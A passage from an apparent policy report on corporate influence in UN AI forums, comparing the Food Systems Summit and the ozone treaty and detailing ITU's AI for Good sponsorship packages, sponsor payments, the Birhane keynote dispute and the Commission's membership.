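Michael Fakhri, then the UN's independent expert on the right to food, had a seat on the Summit's integrating team. In *The right to food*, Fakhri (2021) reported that the process had omitted proposals on corporate power and trade policy. The omission of corporate power was significant because four agrochemical companies control about 60 per cent of the world's seed market. Cotula (2021), in *Food Systems Summit*, adds that the Summit said little about companies promoting unhealthy processed food or about plantations taking over farmers' land. Cotula blamed the lack of clear rules on who decides, which makes it easier for lobbyists to shape an agenda behind the scenes.

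A topic's absence from an agenda is weaker evidence of corporate influence than an internal memo would be. Agribusiness would have wanted to keep corporate power off the agenda, but so might the governments of countries where the companies are based. The omission of trade is less suggestive of corporate influence, since many governments prefer to discuss trade at the World Trade Organization. Canfield and colleagues themselves record that in 2018 and 2019 the American ambassador to the UN's food agencies rebuked the FAO for supporting agroecology, the farming approach that the boycotting groups favoured. Without internal files from the companies, the governments and the Summit's office, nobody can say whose preferences shaped the agenda.

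Researchers know less about what the Summit achieved than about how it was run. One clear achievement is the School Meals Coalition, which governments formed around the Summit to give every child a healthy meal at school by 2030. More than 100 governments have joined, though the coalition concerns what governments buy and requires little of food companies.

Companies' own promises are harder to track. *A collective call to strengthen monitoring and evaluation efforts*, published the year after the Summit, asked how anyone would keep track of the Summit's many commitments and who would hold governments and food companies to them. FIAN (2024), a group that campaigns for the right to food, still saw a bias towards corporate interests in the follow-up, including in the prominence given to digital technology. Fakhri (2025), in *Corporate power and human rights in food systems*, took up corporate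 power, which the Summit had skipped, and argued that its concentration lets a small group of people shape food systems.

*Mapping actor networks in global multi-stakeholder initiatives* counts the members of 30 international food partnerships of this kind. Companies and groups representing them made up 45 per cent of the 813 participants, and two thirds of all participants were based in rich countries. *The rise of multi-stakeholderism, the power of ultra-processed food corporations*, by Slater, Lawrence and colleagues, does similar work on bodies that include makers of ultra-processed food, such as soft drinks and packaged snacks. These counts show that the Summit's balance was not unusual, but they don't show what companies did with their places.

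### Industry experts and the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence for more than a decade. In 1980 producers and users of CFCs set up a lobby group to resist further rules. Substitutes cost more, so without rules there was no market for them, and DuPont largely stopped looking for them.

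In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. American companies also saw that their own government might act alone, leaving them with costs that foreign competitors didn't have. In September 1986 their lobby group came out in favour of international limits on the growth of CFCs. A year later, in Montreal, governments went further and agreed to halve production and use by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, only weeks after its chairman had refused to.

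Companies made their most useful contribution through the expert panels that advised governments under the Montreal Protocol. The Protocol required governments to review its targets regularly on the panels' advice, and the technology panel's organisers recruited many of its members from industry. In 1989 the panel reported that countries could cut CFCs by about 95 per cent by 2000 with methods that already existed or soon would. Governments then agreed in 1990 to end production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996.

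Some of the most valuable members of the technology panels worked for companies that bought CFCs. Electronics manufacturers had thought they couldn't clean circuit boards without them. Engineers at firms such as AT&T and Northern Telecom found they could use other cleaning fluids, or solder in a way that left nothing to clean, and the firms shared these methods with their competitors. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives the panels much of the credit for the speed of the phase-out. Worsening news about the ozone layer also pushed governments to move faster.

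### Why participation worked for ozone

The binding target mattered most. Governments had already decided to eliminate CFCs, so the experts had to say how fast and by what means. An engineer who wanted to protect CFCs could delay the phase-out but not prevent it. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which made it harder for producers to avoid the phase-out by moving to one of them.

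CFC producers had less to lose from a ban if they could sell the substitutes. DuPont earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the chemicals that replaced them. Once a ban was coming, a fast phase-out could even benefit producers, because customers would have to switch to the new products sooner.

Rivalry between companies helped keep the panel's advice honest. If an engineer from a refrigerator company had told the panel that a phase-out before 2005 was impossible, a competitor's engineer who had already tested a CFC-free machine could have refuted the claim. With only one producer represented, the panel might have had to believe it.

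The role of disclosure is less clear. The panels published their members' names and employers, so nobody could pose as independent the way Vettorazzi had, and this probably helped. But the detailed disclosure rules can't explain the earlier success, because governments adopted them only in 1996, as part of a formal code of conduct, after they had agreed on the fastest cuts.

The ozone case also had failures, which tended to occur where one of these conditions was missing. Many farmers who used methyl bromide, another ozone-destroying gas, to kill pests in soil had no substitute they trusted, and American growers obtained exemptions for about a decade after the 2005 deadline. The chemical companies' preferred substitutes for CFCs, HFCs, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to cut those too. Greenpeace had been promoting refrigerators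 that used neither CFCs nor HFCs since 1992. Experts from the chemical industry knew a great deal about replacing one of their companies' products with another, but had less reason to recommend something that anybody could make.

### Agendas, rules and products

| | Tobacco and WHO | Food Systems Summit | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the agenda | WHO and its member governments, while companies tried to change it | Leaders picked by the UN Secretariat, with a business advisory group | Governments |
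| Binding rules on companies' products | None until the treaty took effect in 2005 | None | Yes, from 1989 |
| Was the core product the problem | Yes | For some companies | No, for the largest producer |
| Was industry's part visible | Often hidden | Visible, though its influence on decisions was not | Yes |

DuPont resisted controls for over ten years. It changed its position when governments set a limit and the company could make money within it, so the case does not show that partnership works when companies are honest.

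Yates and colleagues cite a test for public partnerships with large companies. The first question is whether a company's core products improve or damage health. Tobacco companies clearly fail, but food companies are harder to classify because the same firm may sell both bottled water and soft drinks, and the harm from many foods depends on how much people eat. The ozone case suggests that the test should also consider how much of a company's income a rule would threaten. CFCs were more dangerous to the planet than soft drinks, but DuPont could give them up more easily than a soft drinks company could give up soft drinks.

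### Which case AI companies resemble

AI companies resemble tobacco companies in what they stand to lose from regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their income from selling AI, so a rule that delays the release of new models would reduce it. Microsoft and Google have other businesses, but they have spent so much on AI that they would find it hard to treat it as a sideline. AI companies can also use similar methods, such as funding researchers and trade associations and telling developing countries that safety is a rich country's worry. Some developing countries already make a version of that argument for their own reasons, as Malawi did about tobacco.

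The comparison with tobacco is limited because cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, while most people who use AI get something useful from it. There is no public evidence that an AI company has run a campaign against a UN body like the one Philip Morris planned in Boca Raton. That is only mildly reassuring, because WHO learned about the plan a decade later, and only because of lawsuits. Lawsuits have made some AI companies' internal emails public, but nothing on the scale of the tobacco archive.

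The argument for comparing AI with ozone is that a panel would need the developers' knowledge of their own models, just as an ozone panel needs refrigeration engineers. Several large developers also compete with one another, so an expert from one company could challenge another's claim that a safety test is impractical.

The useful experts on ozone knew how to do without the harmful product, and most of the evidence of harm came from university and government scientists. AI companies hold much of the evidence of harm themselves. So did tobacco companies, which knew that their products were addictive and caused cancer and kept that knowledge to themselves. Whether a company resembles the ozone experts or the tobacco companies therefore depends on whether it has a reason to share what it knows, not on whether it has the knowledge.

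The conditions that made industry experts useful under the Montreal Protocol are largely missing from AI governance at present. None of the UN's AI forums can set a binding target, so company experts have no deadline to help meet. Substitutes exist for some risks. For example, a developer can replace a chatbot that gives dangerous advice with a safer version and keep its customers. But if the worry is that models in general are becoming too capable to control, the only substitute may be to delay development, which gives companies nothing to sell. The ozone case also suggests seeking experts from organisations that use AI, not only from developers. Hospitals and banks need the AI they buy to be reliable, and their engineers may be freer to say what works, as engineers at electronics companies were in the ozone case.

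Both comparisons can therefore apply to the same company, depending on what a forum asks it. Its experts could behave much like the ozone engineers if they were asked how to test whether a model helps people make weapons, particularly if a law already required the test. But the company would have as much to lose as a tobacco company if the forum asked whether anyone should release such a model at all.

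The AI for Good Commission is structured more like the Food Systems Summit than like either of the other cases. It has no binding rules, it collects promises, and a UN secretariat chose its leaders. Critics of the Summit objected to an envoy who ran a charity friendly to agribusiness, and one of the Commission's two chairs runs Salesforce, which sells AI.

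## What sponsors pay for and what they receive

Sponsorship of the AI for Good Summit is easier to study than tobacco companies' payments to people around WHO, which the companies hid and the public learned of from court files. ITU tells potential sponsors what each package costs and includes, and it gives its governing Council a yearly list of who paid.

### The 2025 price list

ITU offered two main packages for the 2025 Summit, diamond for 250,000 Swiss francs (CHF) and gold for CHF 150,000. A franc was worth about $1.25 that summer, so a diamond package cost a little over $300,000. ITU's *AI for Good sponsorship brochure 2023* (2023) listed diamond at CHF 200,000 and the next tier at CHF 75,000.

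Each package included the usual trade-fair advertising: floor space for a stand, a filmed interview, blog posts, and the sponsor's logo around the venue, on the website and in a newsletter with about 70,000 subscribers. The rest was access to stages and people. ITU also sold smaller packages, some with substantial access.

| Package | Price (CHF) | Time to speak | Meals and meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
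| Diamond | 250,000 | A main-stage slot, a smaller-stage slot and a welcome address at the speakers' reception | Two seats at the AI governance lunch, one at the UN leaders' lunch, help arranging up to three private meetings |
| Gold | 150,000 | A smaller-stage slot | One seat at the AI governance lunch |
| Gala dinner | 130,000 | A welcome address and a ten-minute presentation | The sponsor's own VIP table at a dinner for up to 250 |
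| Lunch in a private room | 60,000 | A welcome address | The sponsor's own VIP table; ITU sends the invitations |
| Workshop | 35,000 | A two-hour session that the sponsor designs | None listed |

ITU sold some parts of the big packages separately, which allows a rough estimate of what the access cost. Floor space was CHF 1,000 a square metre. A Leaders Pass, which gave entry to the VIP lounge and gala dinner, was CHF 4,900, and a Gold Pass, with priority seating, was CHF 890. A diamond sponsor got 25 square metres, ten Leaders Passes and six Gold Passes, together worth CHF 79,340 at those prices. A gold sponsor got 15 square metres, six Leaders Passes and three Gold Passes, together worth CHF 47,070.

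Without these, the diamond package cost about CHF 171,000 and the gold package about CHF 103,000. The CHF 68,000 difference is roughly what a company paid for the main stage, the welcome address, the lunch with UN leaders, a second seat at the governance lunch, the arranged meetings, a meeting room and a little more publicity.

The workshop is the cheapest item in the table and the closest to buying a place on the agenda. ITU advertised it as a chance to put the sponsor's favourite topics "up for debate and on the agenda". Sponsors could also run a side event elsewhere in Geneva the day before the Summit. ITU required prior approval of the content of side events but listed no such condition for workshops. However, the 2024 Summit had more than 100 sessions, so one workshop was a small part of the programme, and attendance was optional.

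ITU is even more specific about speaking time at the WSIS Forum, its yearly meeting on digital development, held in Geneva the same week as the Summit. ITU's *WSIS Forum 2026 Partnership Packages* gives the top partner, at CHF 250,000, seven minutes on the main stage. Partners paying CHF 150,000 get five minutes, and those paying CHF 100,000 get three. That works out to between CHF 30,000 and CHF 36,000 a minute, though the packages also include a stand, reserved seats at the opening session, and the right to host an invitation-only dinner or lunch. Smaller events cost far less to sponsor. ITU's *Sponsorship Package 3rd UN Virtual Worlds Day 2026* (2026) lists prices from CHF 2,000 to CHF 5,000.

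Summit passes also favour some groups. When ITU began charging for ordinary entry in 2026, it told its Council that government delegations would receive a free package that included Leaders Passes. Campaign groups and charities accredited to the UN in Geneva could have two free Gold Passes each, and ITU's own members would get 25 per cent off every pass. The event listing *AI for Good Global Summit 2026* again priced a Leaders Pass at CHF 4,900. A company that belongs to ITU could therefore send someone to the Leaders Lounge for CHF 3,675, while a charity outside ITU would pay the full price.

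### Who paid

ITU's *AI agents for good* (2025) named the first sponsors of the 2025 Summit, with Microsoft as the only diamond sponsor and the South Korean science ministry and the Japanese communications ministry as gold sponsors. Many more signed up later. ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) lists the amount and purpose of each payment, and payments for the 2025 Summit total about CHF 2.8 million.

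| Contributor | Paid for the 2025 Summit (CHF) | Role in the 2026 Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss foreign ministry | 260,000 | Switzerland is co-convener |
| DLA Piper, a law firm | 250,000 | Gold sponsor |
| China Mobile | 221,000 | Diamond sponsor |
| China Telecom | 187,500 | Diamond sponsor |
| Technology Innovation Institute | 187,500 | Diamond sponsor |
| Microsoft | 180,000 | Diamond sponsor |
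| DeepGreenX | 150,000 | Not listed |
| China Unicom | 136,000 | Diamond sponsor |
| Deloitte | 130,000 | Diamond sponsor |
| South Korean science ministry | 112,500 | Gold sponsor |

Some of these payments equal the list price less the 25 per cent discount that ITU's 2023 brochure offered to its members. The CHF 187,500 payments match a discounted diamond package, and the South Korean payment matches a discounted gold one. China Mobile's total includes CHF 60,000 for a workshop.

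The list of sponsors for 2026 grew in the same way. ITU announced only two diamond sponsors in March, and by late June ITU (2026) listed six. Amazon's cloud division, DLA Piper and ZTE had joined the two ministries as gold sponsors. LEGO sponsored the youth area. IBM, Siemens, HP and Zurich Insurance were networking partners, as were the British mission in Geneva and the UN Development Programme. Huawei and Cisco were among the companies that sponsored sessions.

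Sponsors therefore include governments as well as companies. National and local governments paid about 13 per cent of the money for the 2025 Summit and about three quarters of the roughly CHF 1 million that sponsors gave to that year's WSIS event. The largest WSIS contributors were Switzerland, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, while Microsoft gave CHF 7,000. The two events took place in the same city in the same week, but companies favoured the one about AI. This suggests that they were paying for an audience of possible customers and regulators more than for a link with the UN in general.

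Four of the six diamond sponsors in 2026 belong to governments. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state-owned, and the Technology Innovation Institute is part of an Abu Dhabi government research council. The other two, Microsoft and Deloitte, are private-sector companies. Contributors that ITU lists under China gave about CHF 820,000 for the 2025 Summit, slightly more than the CHF 740,000 from those listed under the United States.

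Four of the 16 technology and industry speakers featured in ITU's June 2026 announcement came from sponsors: Microsoft, Amazon, Deloitte and the Technology Innovation Institute. The others included executives from SpaceX, Salesforce and several music companies that were not on the sponsor list. A sponsorship package guarantees some time on a stage, but none of the three Chinese operators, all diamond sponsors, had a speaker among the 16.

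The largest company payment on ITU's 2025 list was CHF 786,136 from Google for a project on AI skills and robotics, more than three times what any company paid to sponsor the Summit. Microsoft, Amazon and ZTE each gave CHF 100,000 to an ITU coalition that collects pledges to expand internet access. Huawei gave CHF 44,007 to the Broadband Commission, and the satellite company Viasat gave CHF 7,990. Payments of this kind don't put a company's logo on a stage, and they don't appear in lists of event sponsors.

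Until recently, outsiders could trace little of this. ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2024* (2025) gave one total for each contributor but not its purpose, so readers can't tell how much of Microsoft's CHF 315,250 went to the Summit. Its covering note credits member states with 58 per cent of the money, but the payments listed for them add up to about 24 per cent. ITU seems to have swapped their share with that of the European Commission and other international bodies.

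### Why a UN agency sells access

Governments have set the basic unit of ITU dues at CHF 318,000 for 2026 and 2027. ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025) expects income of CHF 332 million over the two years. Member states will provide about 68 per cent of it, and companies, universities and other members about 10 per cent in membership fees. Publication sales and fees for registering satellite networks will each bring in 9 per cent. Sponsorships and other voluntary contributions come on top of this budget. They totalled CHF 24.5 million in 2025. Sponsorship made up CHF 5.2 million of that, equal to about 3 per cent of a year's budget.

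ITU could therefore survive without sponsors, but some of its events probably could not continue in their present form. Its budget has a separate line of CHF 50,000 a year for the WSIS process, which does not include staff time. Sponsors of the 2025 event gave about 20 times that amount.

ITU's finances are under other strains. The *External Auditor's report on ITU's 2024 financial statements* (2025), by Britain's National Audit Office, recorded a deficit of CHF 27.9 million. Most of it came from writing off work on a cancelled headquarters building, and CHF 5.0 million came from the loss of a sponsorship agreement for that building. Satellite fees brought in CHF 7.6 million, little more than half the forecast, but the new budget assumes CHF 14.5 million a year. The audit also found that ITU had spent less than its regular budget allowed, so this was not a crisis. Still, ITU has good reason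 to look for sponsors because its dues are fixed and its fee income is unreliable.

The shortage is worse at UN headquarters. The General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget from $3.72 billion for 2025 to about $3.45 billion for 2026, and the United States, which owes the largest share, was far behind on its dues. In July 2025, the Geneva newsletter *Daily Brief* reported that funding cuts would prevent the UN's human rights chief from delivering 15 reports that year (Jefford, 2025).

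The UN General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue and the Panel gave the Secretary-General no new money for them. Paragraph 10 asks him to support both "within existing resources and mandates", and paragraph 11 encourages companies and other donors to contribute, provided that the contributions are public. Governments thus created the need for outside money and invited companies to help meet it, so critics who blame companies for paying should also ask why governments chose not to.

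### Who funds the Panel

No company appears among the donors to the Panel in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The Panel's staff thank the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and write that without these donors the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The money supported a three-day in-person meeting, more than 60 online meetings and a secretariat, which includes two people who work on fundraising and logistics.

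The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, has its own interest in AI policy. One of its managing directors, Anamitra Deb, co-wrote *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper whose title suggests its argument. A foundation that wants an international AI body to exist would naturally pay for one, which is a different motive from wanting to sell AI.

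Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the UN names the donors but does not give the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and help in kind. They say this "is not evidence of capture", but want itemised figures and would prefer donors to pay into a common pool. Dignum is not an opponent of the Panel, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. The website that published the article has itself received money from the Omidyar Network, as its editors disclosed.

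The General Assembly asked for contributions to be made public but did not say whether that includes the amounts. As a result, anyone can look up how much China Telecom paid towards a trade fair, but not how much Germany paid towards the UN's scientific assessment of AI.

### What tied money does to priorities

Donors often tie a contribution to a purpose, which can change an agency's work without anyone ordering it to change. Suppose an agency has $10 million from dues and spends half on testing AI systems for dangers and half on helping countries adopt AI. Donors then offer $5 million that it may spend only on adoption. Testing falls from half of the agency's spending to a third, although its budget is still $5 million. If the donors' projects also need $1 million of staff time that the donors don't pay for, and the agency takes this from testing, the testing budget falls to $4 million.

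Something like the last step could happen at ITU. ITU expects to recover CHF 1.2 million a year from donors towards the cost of supporting their projects, about 6 per cent of what donors gave for projects in 2025. If the support costs more than that, dues cover the rest.

Sridhar and Woods argued in *Trojan Multilateralism* (2013) that tied funding in global health lets donors pursue their own aims through bodies that all governments appear to run together. The World Health Organization is the best-known example. Around 2018 and 2019, about a quarter of its spending went on eradicating polio, largely because donors had given money for that purpose. Governments had voted to eradicate polio in 1988, but donors made the effort far larger than most of the organisation's other work. In 2022 governments agreed to raise their dues in stages to cover half of the organisation's core budget.

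Tied money can also make the work worse. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, examined 7,571 projects at the World Bank and five other development bodies. Projects with tied funding performed worse and were less cost-effective, which they attributed to donors' extra reporting demands. Most of the donors in this research are governments, and none of it concerns AI. It shows that tied money can affect what an agency works on and how well it does that work, but it doesn't show how much a company gains from a fairly small contribution.

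ITU's 2025 list suggests that its donors, governments as well as companies, mostly pay to spread AI. The AI projects on it concern skills, farming advice, early warnings of disasters and training in standards. No contribution is labelled as being for testing AI systems for dangers or for regulating them. ITU may still work on those subjects, since it can use its regular budget for them and some of the labels are vague.

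The Panel's first report doesn't fit this pattern. Tucker and colleagues complain that it emphasizes the most advanced models and catastrophic risk too much, and the harms people already suffer too little. They trace this to the research interests of some prominent members and don't suggest that any donor asked for it. In a body of scientists, the choice of members may matter more than the source of funding.

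### The Birhane keynote

The best-known dispute about sponsors and content took place at the 2025 Summit. ITU had invited Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, to give a keynote on 8 July. She had sent an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead.

According to Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, organisers told her two hours before her talk that it needed substantial changes. She could either hold an on-stage conversation without slides or remove the parts they objected to. They went through the slides together, and Birhane took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". In *AI for good, with caveats*, an interview with Goudarzi (2025) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she said she also removed a slide about Meta downloading pirated data.

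Birhane refused to remove one slide, which read "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that the slide wouldn't single out those companies. They then told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later. Birhane thinks they may have worried about publicity, because another speaker had just suggested that she talk to *The New York Times*. She gave the talk with the slide included. The first five or six minutes are missing from the video, and she says nobody told her why.

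ITU replied that speakers were "welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society, according to Coda Story, which published a shorter version of Birhane's account. Coda noted that ITU did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told Coda that nobody from ITU had contacted her or apologised.

Three of the five companies on the slide paid to sponsor that Summit: Microsoft gave CHF 180,000, Amazon's cloud division CHF 75,000 and Cisco CHF 60,000. Google paid for the skills project but is not on the list of Summit sponsors, and Palantir doesn't appear in ITU's payments. Birhane concluded that the organisers put the interests of big technology companies and sponsors first. No public source shows that a sponsor asked for any of the changes, and she doesn't claim that one did.

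There are at least two other explanations. Organisers may have protected sponsors without being asked, because they expected complaints or wanted the companies to return. This would still be a result of sponsorship, but there would be no request to find. Or the organisers may have been avoiding controversy of every kind. Most of the cuts concerned Israel and Gaza, and a UN agency with 194 member states has reasons unrelated to companies to be cautious about that subject. The organisers also objected to the slide about Meta, which was not on ITU's list of contributors for 2025. But avoiding controversy explains the end of the dispute less well, because by then the references to Israel were gone and the organisers were objecting only to company logos.

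The episode is good evidence that organisers tried to soften criticism of named companies at a UN event, but weak evidence about why. ITU's unreleased emails from the week it had the slides would probably settle that question.

Birhane also counted the speakers on the 2025 main stage. Of 82, 37 (45 per cent) came from industry, five (6 per cent) from academia and three (4 per cent) from civil society. By ITU's own breakdown, industry and start-ups made up 28 per cent of attendees in 2024, academics 14 per cent, and charities and campaign groups 9 per cent. The gap between speakers and attendees is large, though the years differ and the categories may too.

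### Selling access and selling policy

The price list shows that ITU sells access. In 2025 a company could pay for a seat at a lunch with UN leaders and for help getting private meetings. No package includes a vote, a chance to edit a text, a place on a panel or any say over other people's speeches.

Access can still affect policy without anyone asking for a favour. An official who has lunch with a company's executive may return to work with a better understanding of that company's problems. Huawei's Swiss subsidiary paid CHF 45,000 for a lunch on AI standards at the 2025 Summit. If ITU later adopted a standard that suited Huawei, the company's engineers would be a more likely explanation than the lunch, because they already take part in ITU's standards work. To show that the lunch mattered, a researcher would need evidence that somebody at ITU changed a draft because of it.

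Sponsors also compete with one another. Microsoft and three Chinese state companies bought the same package in 2026, and they are unlikely to want the same rules on cloud computing or exports. But they all benefit if governments see AI mainly as a source of solutions. The stage slots in ITU's packages serve that interest, because the list describes them as presentations of a company's "AI for good" uses. ITU offered no slot for presenting a product that had caused harm. The effect on the agenda comes from the format, which ITU designed, so it would be much the same whichever companies paid.

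A company that wants to change what ITU writes can take part in its work on technical standards by becoming an Associate, a limited kind of member, for CHF 10,600 a year. Sponsoring one day of coffee breaks at the 2025 Summit cost about twice as much.

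## Who holds the seats and who writes the standards

The simplest way to look for corporate influence in a UN forum is to count the people in it. A researcher sorts units such as members, speakers or written proposals into categories and calculates each category's share, and anyone with the same list can repeat the count.

The hard part of measuring business's share of seats is deciding who counts as business. Suppose an expert panel has ten members: four company employees, three professors and three government officials. Two of the professors have research grants from companies, and one official previously worked for a company for ten years. Business holds 40 per cent of the seats if members are classified by current employer, 60 per cent if company grants also count, and 70 per cent if past jobs count too. None of these figures is wrong, but a campaigner and a company will probably quote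 different ones.

Industry's share of seats is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Industry held many seats on the Montreal Protocol's technology panels, which would have been much more worrying if the panels had been deciding whether to ban CFCs.

### Lobbyists at the climate summits

The best-known counts of this kind concern the UN's yearly climate conference, the COP. Since 2021, campaign groups have searched the provisional list of participants that the UN publishes for fossil fuel lobbyists. Most of these groups now belong to a coalition called Kick Big Polluters Out. Until 2025 they counted any delegate they could reasonably assume was there to influence policy for the fossil fuel industry. This covered staff of oil companies and trade associations, including those in government delegations.

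| Summit | Campaigners' count |
|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | 503 people |
| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | 636 people |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | 2,456 people |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | 1,773 people |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | About 1,600 people |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | 103 organisations |

The number of lobbyists nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, but it is unclear how much lobbying itself increased. The Dubai summit was far larger than the previous one, and it was the first to require participants to state whom they represented, which made lobbyists easier to identify. The number fell after Dubai, but so did attendance. In Belém, one participant in 25 was a lobbyist, according to Enternasyonal Dayanışma's *COP31 fosil yakıt şirketleriyle dolu!* (2026), a report on a Turkish left-wing news site.

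The 2026 figure isn't comparable with the others because the coalition changed both its unit and its definition. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) counts organisations, and only those with a poor score from InfluenceMap, a research group that rates companies' lobbying on climate policy. It covers technology, farming and food companies as well as fossil fuels. Enternasyonal Dayanışma breaks the 103 down into 60 fossil fuel organisations, 16 that financed fossil fuels, six in farming and food, three large technology companies and 20 that represented several industries. These add up to 105, so either some organisations appear twice or one of the figures is wrong.

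The new definition has the advantage of selecting organisations by what they have done to climate policy, whereas the old one would probably have counted an oil company's employee who had come to discuss wind farms. But the new one leaves out any company that InfluenceMap hasn't scored, and it gives an organisation with one delegate the same weight as the International Emissions Trading Association, which had 29.

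The coalition also said that the organisations together sent more delegates than some of the countries most at risk from climate change. Anderson (2026) led *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* with this comparison. It is striking but not very informative, because it sets more than 100 organisations against one small country at a time.

*COP31* (Gulati, 2026) reports that Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, made its own count inside national delegations. Of the 218 business participants in Australia's delegation, 43 had links to fossil fuels. EU governments registered 780 business delegates, 98 per cent of them on "overflow" badges, which governments can give to people beyond their core delegation. Across all countries, 19 per cent of national delegates chose not to disclose their relationship with whoever had nominated them, or 42 per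 cent if those who described themselves only as guests are included. Any count of lobbyists inside delegations is therefore likely to be too low.

Counting lobbyists may change who attends. In a campaigner's report, *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*, Sabido (2026) credits public pressure for the fall, though France and Belgium still brought some. Governments can avoid this kind of embarrassment fairly easily by inviting fewer lobbyists. Companies may also have lost interest in the summit for their own reasons, and those that lose their badges can still contact ministers directly.

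The link between lobbyists and results is much weaker than the counts suggest. COP31 ended without a joint outcome document, and in Bianet's *COP31* (2026) the organisers of a rival People's Climate Summit said lobbyists' interests had been protected. But the Dubai summit, which had the most lobbyists on record, was the first at which governments agreed to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. Campaigners can reply that the Dubai text also made room for "transitional fuels", wording that gas producers wanted. Gas-exporting governments wanted it too, though, and a list of participants can't show which group secured it.

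### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum resembles the Dialogue more closely than the climate talks do. Governments agreed to create it at a UN summit in 2005, and it has met every year since 2006. It makes no binding decisions, and companies, campaign groups and engineers attend alongside governments. The UN Secretary-General appoints an advisory group of about 40 people from all these sectors to help choose the themes and sessions. Counting each sector's advisers is therefore a better way to study agenda-setting power than counting its attendees.

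The forum's categories are hard to use because participants choose their own. Nadia Tjahja, Trisha Meyer and Jamal Shahin, who study internet governance, have examined how people at the forum identify themselves and move between groups over the years. Someone may attend for a charity one year and for a company a few years later, with the same contacts and many of the same opinions. The "technical community" category is a particular problem, since many of the engineers who run the internet work for companies. In 2022 the Secretary-General chose Vint Cerf to chair a new leadership panel for the forum. Cerf helped to design the internet and was also a vice-president of Google, so he could reasonably be counted under either the technical community or business.

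The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, asked session organisers at the forum to fill in "gender report cards" recording how many women attended and spoke, and whether the session discussed gender at all. Researchers could similarly count company speakers and check whether sessions with more of them spent less time on liability or market power. Nobody seems to have done this for the AI forums, although recordings of many Summit sessions are online.

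The political scientist Madeline Carr argued in 2015 that open participation in internet governance can strengthen those who already have power. Campaigners' presence gives the process legitimacy, but governments and companies with more resources still get most of what they want. If Carr is right, a forum with perfectly balanced numbers could favour the powerful as much as an unbalanced one, and it would be harder to criticise.

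### The Commission's 44 founding members

ITU and its partners announced the founding members of the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) lists all 44. By current employer, they divide as follows.

| Sector | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investment firms | 27 | 61% |
| Industry associations | 1 | 2% |
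| Governments | 8 | 18% |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 6 | 14% |
| Non-profit organisations | 2 | 5% |
| Universities | 0 | 0% |

The industry association is the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators. Business has 28 of the 44 seats, or 64 per cent, if the GSMA is included, and a majority even if it is not. Jesper Brodin, one of the two non-profit members, chairs the B Team, a group of business leaders that promotes responsible business, and used to run the largest operator of IKEA stores. Counting him as a business member raises the share to 66 per cent. The other non-profit member, Father Eric Salobir, heads the Human Technology Foundation and advises the Holy See.

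The news site Common Dreams was less accurate in describing the Commission as "full of Big Tech executives". Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have seats, but Apple, Meta and OpenAI don't. Of the 27 companies, 11 sell AI models, chips, computing power or other technology, including three specialist AI developers, Anthropic, Cohere and Sakana AI. Another five are phone operators or have large phone businesses, and two are investment firms. The other nine, including Pfizer, FedEx, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal and the cheese company Bel, mostly use AI or advise others on it. Companies that buy a technology can be useful advisers on it, as electronics firms were on the ozone panels. But those firms sent engineers, while the Commission's members are mostly chief executives.

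Four of the eight governments on the Commission are African (Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo), and the others are Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan and Singapore. Nigeria is the most populous of these countries, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has a seat. At least 12 of the companies are American, and one, ZTE, is Chinese. Axios had named Saudi Arabia among the governments taking part, but the final list doesn't include it.

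Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, welcomed the eight seats as stronger representation for the continent. Only six of the commission's members represent an African government, the African Union or an African company. The eight presumably include Africans who hold posts elsewhere, such as Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Counting by nationality is fair, but Okonjo-Iweala's job is to serve all WTO members.

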